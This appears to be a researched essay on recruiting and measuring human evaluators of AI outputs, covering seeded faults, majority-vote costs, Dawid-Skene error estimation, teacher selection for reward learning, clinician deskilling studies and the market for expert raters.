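People and models still made different mistakes. On 12.7% of the questions, unassisted raters were right and Sonnet was wrong. A perfect way of choosing between them would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But the methods the researchers tried, mostly based on confidence, did slightly worse on average than always using whichever source was better. The fact-checking experiment succeeded partly because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to when it was wrong.

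A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues supports this. As Jain and colleagues summarise it, people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone, and they add more when they are better than the AI at the task. A layperson rating a model that has become better than her at the task lacks that advantage.

### When help only moves the trust

If an evaluator cannot confirm a criticism, the criticism is itself a credence good. Suppose the AI reviewer tells the founder that the revenue query also assigns late-night sales to the wrong month because of a time-zone error. This could be true, but he can't tell, so he has to trust the reviewer instead of the query.

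This matters most when faults are rare. Suppose 2% of outputs are faulty, and an AI critic objects to 80% of the faulty outputs and 10% of the sound ones. Only 14% of its objections are right, like those of the rater described earlier. An evaluator who accepts every objection wrongly rejects the same sound outputs. If she instead judged each objection herself and was right 90% of the time, about 60% of her rejections would be right, and she would still catch 72% of the faults. An expert may therefore gain much more from the same critic than a layperson.

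An assistant that is usually right creates a different problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that people were hard to help once they had seen the output of an AI system they knew was mostly but not always correct. An evaluator who has found nineteen verdicts correct has good reason to accept the twentieth without checking, and doing so will usually save her time. But the developer is paying her to catch the wrong ones. Shi and colleagues suggest asking raters for their own verdict before showing them any advice, but did not test this.

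### Doctors who stop using AI

People who rely on an assistant might also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark suspected growths on the screen. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before and after the system was introduced. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

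Calculating p from these rates requires knowing how many patients had an adenoma, which nobody knows. If 40% did in both periods, the doctors' p would have fallen from 0.71 to 0.56. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the drop in detection may mostly involve less dangerous growths.

The centres' workload rose at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for people on their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that this workload could explain the drop. He also questioned whether doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months,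 and said they might have changed their habits instead.

Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop. But even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%. The AI may have only partly made up for lost skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed another interpretation, that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other parts of the examination, such as making sure they see the whole bowel. This shift becomes unsafe if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails. They recommended regular work without AI and separate records of performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their own study as hypothesis-generating.

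In a later trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies and found no lasting loss of skill (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

| Examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
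| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI system helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The trial could have missed a modest loss of skill, because some doctors did few examinations in the last phase. The less experienced doctors also took part for about two years, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss.

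The results do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a rater who has an AI assistant for only some tasks.

Other research is mostly reassuring but limited. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a three-year study at one centre where doctors' detection without AI did not decline, and improved among those who were already good at it. The study team included developers of the AI system. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, but the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*,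 a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in just one study, the Polish one. None of this research tested people who judge AI outputs.

### The supply of people who can check

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) examines the supply of competent checkers across the whole economy. In its model, the cost of automating work falls exponentially as computing power and knowledge accumulate, but people's time and experience limit how far the cost of checking that work can fall. As a result, companies have a growing amount of unchecked work. The software company that He and colleagues studied fits this prediction, since its pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half.

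Catalini and colleagues call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut" for companies and warn that systems that share assumptions can reinforce each other's errors. Data from Shi and colleagues give this some support. The correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's mistakes and a model's.

Catalini also expects automation to reduce the number of people who can check work. People learn to check work partly by doing it. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, he told Murray that AI is taking over the entry-level work where they gain that experience. The shop's accountant learned to look for double-counted refunds by tracing a missing $4,000. If an AI system had reconciled the books for him, he might never have learned this.

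The idea that companies will have fewer competent reviewers is still a prediction. Murray mentions research in which employment among younger workers in AI-exposed jobs fell by around 16%, though AI may not be the only cause. That figure measures jobs rather than skill, so it does not show that companies already have fewer competent reviewers. Junior staff might also learn to check work in other ways, such as by reviewing AI outputs alongside an expert.

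If Catalini is right, companies may not notice the problem for years. Suppose a company has 100 reviewers, loses 5% of them each year and takes five years to train a replacement. If it stopped hiring juniors today, those already in training would keep the number at 100 for five years. After ten years it would have about 77 reviewers, and anyone it hired then would take another five years to train.

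## Which evaluators to recruit

Skilled reviewers are expensive, and companies may have fewer of them in ten years, so developers should save them for the attributes that cheaper evaluators can't judge. Developers have to identify those attributes by testing evaluators, because neither a person's confidence nor their job title shows which faults they will catch.

### Matching attributes to evaluators

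The most useful tool for this is the seeded fault, an error that someone plants in an output to measure how often an evaluator finds it. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. List the attributes that matter, and decide how much harm a missed fault in each would do.
2. Plant faults in some outputs and leave others sound. Ask a few people from each candidate group to review them in the time that raters will really have.
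3. For each attribute, count the seeded faults each group points out and the sound outputs it rejects.
4. Give the attribute to the cheapest group that finds enough faults without too many false alarms.
5. If no group judges an attribute well by inspection, collect practitioners' ratings after they have used the output.
6. Repeat the measurement with each new model.

Suppose a developer is training a model to write database queries for small shops and explain them. She tries four groups on 50 seeded faults of each sort. An explanation counts as unclear if other shop owners misunderstood it in an earlier test. She might get results like these:

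| Seeded faults found | Shop owners | Accountants | Data engineers | Security specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong totals | 2% | 10% | 90% | 70% |
| Security flaws | 0% | 0% | 20% | 84% |
| Unclear explanations | 90% | 60% | 40% | 30% |

She should pay data engineers to check the totals and security specialists to check security, and let shop owners judge the explanations. If she asked the engineers for one overall score instead, they would approve most of the insecure queries and many explanations that shop owners can't follow. Nobody needs to rate the queries' speed, because she can time them on a large database.

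Only shop owners can say whether the monthly figures help them run their shops, and only after a few months, so she would have to ask them again then. Where existing records show how an output would turn out, simulated hindsight could save her the wait.

A test with fifty faults is enough to show a difference between engineers and accountants, but not to measure either group's detection rate precisely. If the engineers find 45 of the 50, their true rate could plausibly be from about 78% to 97%. That may be precise enough for sales figures, but for drug doses the developer would want a larger test and probably two specialists on each answer.

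The faults in the test have to change as the model changes. Once a model stops counting refunds twice, a rater's skill at catching that mistake is a poor predictor of how many of the model's remaining mistakes she will find. The developer can collect new faults from users' complaints, or have a specialist spend a whole day looking for them in outputs that raters get ten minutes to check.

### What a majority vote costs

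Several cheap raters can sometimes replace one expert. If a question has two possible answers and each rater is independently right with probability a, a majority does better than any one of them as long as a is above 0.5. To be right 90% of the time, as a good expert might be, the majority needs roughly

1.64a(1 − a) / (a − 0.5)²

raters. This number depends mostly on how far each rater is above chance. If that margin halves, the developer needs about four times as many people.

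*Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, gives pay rates published by Mercor, which supplies specialists to AI developers. Simple tasks pay $12 to $25 an hour, while Mercor's experts average $111. If a verdict takes six minutes, it costs $2 from someone paid $20 an hour and about $11 from an expert at the average rate.

| Accuracy of each rater | Votes needed to be right 90% of the time | Cost at $2 a vote |
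|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | $10 |
| 70% | 9 | $18 |
| 60% | 41 | $82 |
| 55% | About 160 | $320 |
| 52% | About 1,000 | $2,000 |
| 50% | No number is enough | – |

At these rates, laypeople are cheaper than the expert only if each is right at least about 75% of the time. If each is right less than half the time, adding votes makes the result worse. For example, the majority vote of 41 raters who are each right 40% of the time is right only about 10% of the time.

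Some experts cost much more than $111. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), a PYMNTS article that cites Bloomberg, reports that recruiters have offered a civil rights attorney up to $400 an hour. Her verdict would cost $40. Laypeople who were right 65% of the time could match an expert who was right 90% of the time with 17 votes, for $34. If they were right only 60% of the time, the votes needed would cost twice as much as the attorney's verdict.

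An expert may also need longer than six minutes. If the average Mercor expert took half an hour, her verdict would cost about $56, which is still less than the cost of 41 votes.

An evaluator with higher hourly pay can also cost less per fault found. PYMNTS gives a top rate of $120 an hour for software engineers, or $12 for a query that takes six minutes to check. If 2% of queries have a wrong total and an engineer finds 90% of those faults, the developer pays about $670 for each one she finds. A shop owner who is paid $20 an hour and finds 2% of the faults costs $5,000 per fault found.

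### When raters share a blind spot

The voting calculation assumes that raters make unrelated mistakes, but laypeople rely on many of the same surface cues, so many of them will misjudge the same answers.

Suppose that on 80% of outputs each rater is right 70% of the time. On the other 20%, a fluent mistake misleads most people, and each rater is right only 20% of the time. Average accuracy is 60%. If raters were that accurate on every output and erred independently, a majority of 41 votes would be right about 90% of the time. But here the majority will be right about nearly all the ordinary outputs and wrong about nearly all the misleading ones, so it will be right about 80% of the time, even with a thousand votes.

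Voting can hide faults that a single rater would have caught. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, laypeople rejected 13% of the low-accuracy medical answers. If nine people like them voted independently, the majority would reject only 0.3% of those answers, because five or more of them would rarely reject the same one.

A developer could instead send an answer to an expert whenever at least one of the nine laypeople rejects it. The expert would then see 71% of the low-accuracy answers and, because each layperson rejected 5% of the high-accuracy ones, 37% of those too. This would save her some reading, but 29% of the low-accuracy answers would never reach her, or more if the laypeople tend to miss the same ones.

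### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Seeding faults costs money, and a developer may already have thousands of ratings with no record of which were right. Dawid and Skene (1979) addressed a similar problem with patient records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their method estimates how often each observer makes each kind of error, even when nobody knows the true answer.

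A simple example shows why this can work. Ann, Ben and Carl answer questions that each have two possible answers. Ann is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Carl 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The developer sees only how often each pair agrees, which is 74% of the time for Ann and Ben, 58% for Ann and Carl, and 56% for Ben and Carl.

For each pair, let c be twice their rate of agreement minus 1. This gives 0.48 for Ann and Ben, 0.16 for Ann and Carl, and 0.12 for Ben and Carl. Ann's accuracy must then be

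½ + ½√(0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12) = 0.9.

Ann stands out because Ben and Carl each agree with her more often than they agree with each other. Each pair would agree just as often if the three raters' accuracies were 10%, 20% and 40%, so the developer has to assume that most raters do better than chance.

The full method allows for more raters and more possible answers. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for a modern version, describes two alternating steps. The software uses the raters' responses and their current error rates to estimate the probability that each possible answer is correct. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. It keeps separate error rates for each true answer, so a developer can see how often a rater misses faults and how often she raises false alarms.

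The method fails badly when raters share a misconception. Suppose two laypeople replace Ben and Carl. Each is right 60% of the time, but they agree with each other on 90% of questions. Ann is still right 90% of the time, and she agrees with each of them on 58%. The same formula gives an estimated accuracy of 59% for Ann and 95% for each layperson. A developer who weighted votes by these estimates would largely ignore Ann, the only expert.

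Measuring agreement between evaluators is a good way to find people who click at random, because they match the others only by chance. To check whether a group is right, the developer still needs some questions with known answers, which it would get by planting a few faults in ordinary work.

### Choosing which rater to ask

A rater who is excellent on one question may be hopeless on the next. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, pointed out that standard RLHF treats all feedback as if it came from the same source. In their model, a teacher who compares two outputs with true values r₁ and r₂ prefers the first with probability

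1 / (1 + e^(−β(r₁ − r₂))).

An evaluator with a β of 0 is guessing, while one with a large β nearly always picks the better output. An evaluator's β varies with the comparison, so a tax adviser might have a high β for tax returns and a low one for software.

They tested this by training simulated agents to balance a pole on a cart and to walk. Each agent learned from four artificial teachers, each reliable about a different kind of behaviour. Asking the teacher most reliable on each comparison, instead of a random one, raised the average score from 396 to 756 for balancing and from 259 to 890 for walking. The walking gain is clear, but the balancing scores varied so much across the five runs that chance could explain the gain there.

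Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the algorithm the teachers' true reliability, which they acknowledge no developer would know for real people. Some comparisons also fell outside every teacher's field. A developer would have a similar problem if raters had to choose between a query with a security flaw and one with an unclear explanation, because shop owners would miss the flaw and security specialists would usually miss the lack of clarity. This is a good reason to ask about one attribute at a time.

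*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds the cost of each teacher and when to ask at all. In its main example, a system that recommends conferences to a doctoral student has to learn from professors how relevant different types of paper are to her. Applied papers have a true relevance of 8 and benchmark papers 5, but the system isn't given those scores.

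A less reliable professor can teach the system more. A perfect one would prefer applied papers every time, whether the scores were 8 and 5 or 6 and 5. A professor with a β of 0.5 would prefer them 82% of the time at 8 and 5 but only 62% of the time at 6 and 5, so how often she errs shows the size of the difference. This effect can be too small to use. The noisy professor in the paper has a β of 0.01, so she would prefer applied papers 50.75% and 50.25% of the time, and it would take tens of thousands of answers to tell those rates apart. A developer with human experts can ask them how serious a fault is, as WMT does with its translators.

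Across 20 simulated versions of the task, the system that chose when and whom to ask earned more than systems that collected feedback for a fixed period, and did much better than one that got a random professor each time. In a simulated vaccine trial, where feedback came from Covid tests instead of professors, a system that never paid for a test earned slightly more on average but never learned which vaccine worked best. Developers who don't measure their raters may likewise save money but learn less.

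In both papers, β is never below 0, so a teacher can be useless but not misleading. Someone who consistently prefers answers with invented quotations doesn't fit the model, and asking her more questions would do harm.

Other papers address parts of the same problem. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) describes a method that chooses questions by how valuable their answers are likely to be. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) presents a method that divides problems into regions and learns which experts to follow in each. This second method learns from how past decisions turned out, so it suits experience attributes much better than credence attributes.

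*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that saves money by asking people only about the cases where the system is most uncertain. This works when the system's uncertainty predicts its mistakes, but a reward model that has learned its raters' blind spot may be highly confident in those cases, so people would never be asked about them. A developer who uses this method should also send specialists some outputs chosen at random.

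### The market for specialists

Developers have already moved a long way from crowd workers towards paid specialists. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, explains that chatbots trained on workers' ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable. Coding was an exception because software can test whether code works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work.

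The feature describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers and long checklists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took hours. With such a checklist, a cheaper grader or a model can catch faults that otherwise only the expert would have recognised. But the checklist covers only the faults the expert thought of, and a better model may make different ones.

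Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that Mercor's valuation doubled in about a year. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) cites the company's chief executive as saying that its annualised gross revenue has reached $3 billion.

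That chief executive, Brendan Foody, claims that Mercor's network has more than five million experts, but the company told 凤凰网 that only about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, also says that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models grow more capable. He sells that knowledge, so he has an interest in the claim.

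The article *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan suggests that demand for any one specialty may not last. Projects shrink once a model has learned the skill, and a speech and language consultant said that within a few weeks the model needed her expertise less. Dagens PS describes a mathematician who writes problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, and then watches ChatGPT answer them in half an hour. Total demand could still grow as developers move to new specialties, but a developer can't assume that the specialists who were worth their fee last year still are.

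Al Bayan also mentions advertisements offering venture capital partners up to $1,000 an hour. At that rate, 41 laypeople who are each 60% accurate would become cheaper than the expert, if their mistakes were independent.

### How GDPval used its experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail what specialist evaluation involves. GDPval is OpenAI's test of how well models do real work in 44 occupations, such as nursing, law and engineering. The professionals who wrote its tasks needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI chose fewer than 10% of applicants.

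OpenAI then recruited more experts in each occupation to grade the results. These graders compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which, though they may sometimes have recognized a model's work by its style.

Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie as half an agreement with either verdict. Ignoring ties, the formula used for the dietitians implies that each expert gave the usual verdict about 82% of the time. A majority of three experts judging independently would give it about 92% of the time, so GDPval's use of three graders for each piece of work seems sensible.

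The experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. When OpenAI asked other experts to review GPT-5's losing entries, they judged the model's work to be better in 23% of their ratings. An automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other, but it did less well on OpenAI's more capable models.

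This kind of grading is slow. A review took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at the median wage for the occupation, while doing the task from scratch took 404 minutes and cost $361. Three reviews cost about 70% as much as having a professional do the task. At Mercor's average rate, even one review would cost about $200. Few developers could afford to train a model on many judgments like these, so developers need to know which attributes can be graded without them.

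### Where laypeople and practitioners should decide

Specialists are the wrong people to ask whether a layperson can follow an explanation. *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) describes the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners stops helping people who know more and can even hinder them. In one experiment on coordinate geometry, students who knew little did better after studying worked examples than after solving practice problems, but the choice made no significant difference for students who knew more. An expert who judges an explanation by what helps her might cut examples that a beginner needs.

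In *ExPerT* (2026), participants saw a chatbot's standard answer to each of their questions, along with answers adjusted to their level of expertise, either as they had described it or as software had guessed it. They were generally more satisfied with the adjusted answers. A chatbot trained only on specialists' preferences may learn to write for specialists.

A developer can easily check whether readers understood an explanation by asking them a question about it. If several readers give the same wrong answer, the explanation is unclear, even if they liked it.

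Specialists may also impose their own tastes. Professional translators can mark down a phrase that ordinary readers would prefer, and the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies each had a different idea of good care. Specialists have no more authority than the people who will use the output when a preference has nothing to do with correctness or safety.

Practitioners know things about their own company that outside specialists can't. Foody points out that professional work depends on how a particular company does the job, including its systems, policies and standards. A lawyer hired through a platform may find no fault in a contract, while an employee sees at once that it contains a term his company never accepts. The employee can also say whether the draft saved him any work, although METR's trial with developers showed that such judgments can be very wrong.

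Laypeople, practitioners and specialists will sometimes rank the same two answers differently. Averaging their scores would let a medical answer's pleasant tone make up for a dangerous dose. A better method would be to have a specialist rule out any answer with a serious fault, then let users choose among the rest.

### Choosing the experts

A founder who can't judge a database query will also find it hard to judge the engineer he hires to check it. Her expertise, like the query's correctness, is a credence attribute for him because he lacks the knowledge to assess it. He could hire another engineer to interview her, but he would have the same difficulty choosing that engineer.

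Platforms mostly screen evaluators through interviews. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that applicants talk to an AI avatar, which assesses the technical depth of their answers but also tracks their speaking pace and how often they say "um". Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, and some rejected applicants with doctorates can't see why others got in. Someone who speaks fluently about contract law may still miss a bad clause, so an interview can lead a platform to mistake fluency for expertise, as a layperson might when reading a polished answer.

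OpenAI had this problem with GDPval too. At first, its researchers reviewed every task themselves and promoted the professionals who consistently wrote good ones to reviewers. This meant AI researchers were judging work in dozens of occupations other than their own. They could probably tell when a task had been written carelessly, but not always when it contained a mistake.

A track record helps if somebody could see how the work turned out. A tax adviser whose returns have survived many audits has given evidence of skill that an interview can't provide. A therapist's record is much harder to interpret, because her clients might have recovered anyway, and a long career may only show that nobody traced her mistakes to her.

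Seeded faults are more useful because the recruiter doesn't need expertise to mark the test. If he knows the fault is in line 40, he can see whether the candidate pointed to line 40. Suppose he gives each candidate 20 faults and accepts anyone who finds at least 16. Someone who finds 90% of such faults on average has a 96% chance of passing, and someone who finds 50% has a 0.6% chance.

Even this test can let in too many weak candidates when most applicants are weak. If 1,000 applicants find 50% of faults and ten find 90%, about six of the 1,000 and nearly all of the ten would pass, so more than a third of those he accepted would be weak. A second test with 20 new faults would remove almost all of the weak ones. He should also include sound outputs, so that candidates can't pass by objecting to everything.

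Somebody still has to plant the faults, but this takes far fewer trusted people than judging every candidate. It's also easier than finding faults, because a specialist can start from a sound answer and break it. But her test will leave out any mistake she wouldn't recognise. Faults discovered through use, such as a bug that caused an outage, can fill some of that gap because finding them didn't depend on her judgment.

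Raters who do well at recruitment may do worse later. Bianet describes a communications specialist whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when she ran over. A rater who found 90% of faults in an hour might find far fewer in 15 minutes. In Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Mercor spokeswoman said the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI, which meant their employers were paying specialist rates for a model's opinion. Developers can watch for both problems by secretly planting faults in ordinary work, including some that current models are known to miss.

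None of this works where specialists disagree about what counts as a fault, as the psychiatrists did. A recruiter can find out which psychiatrists read every reply carefully and judge the same reply the same way twice, but must still decide whose idea of good care the chatbot should follow.
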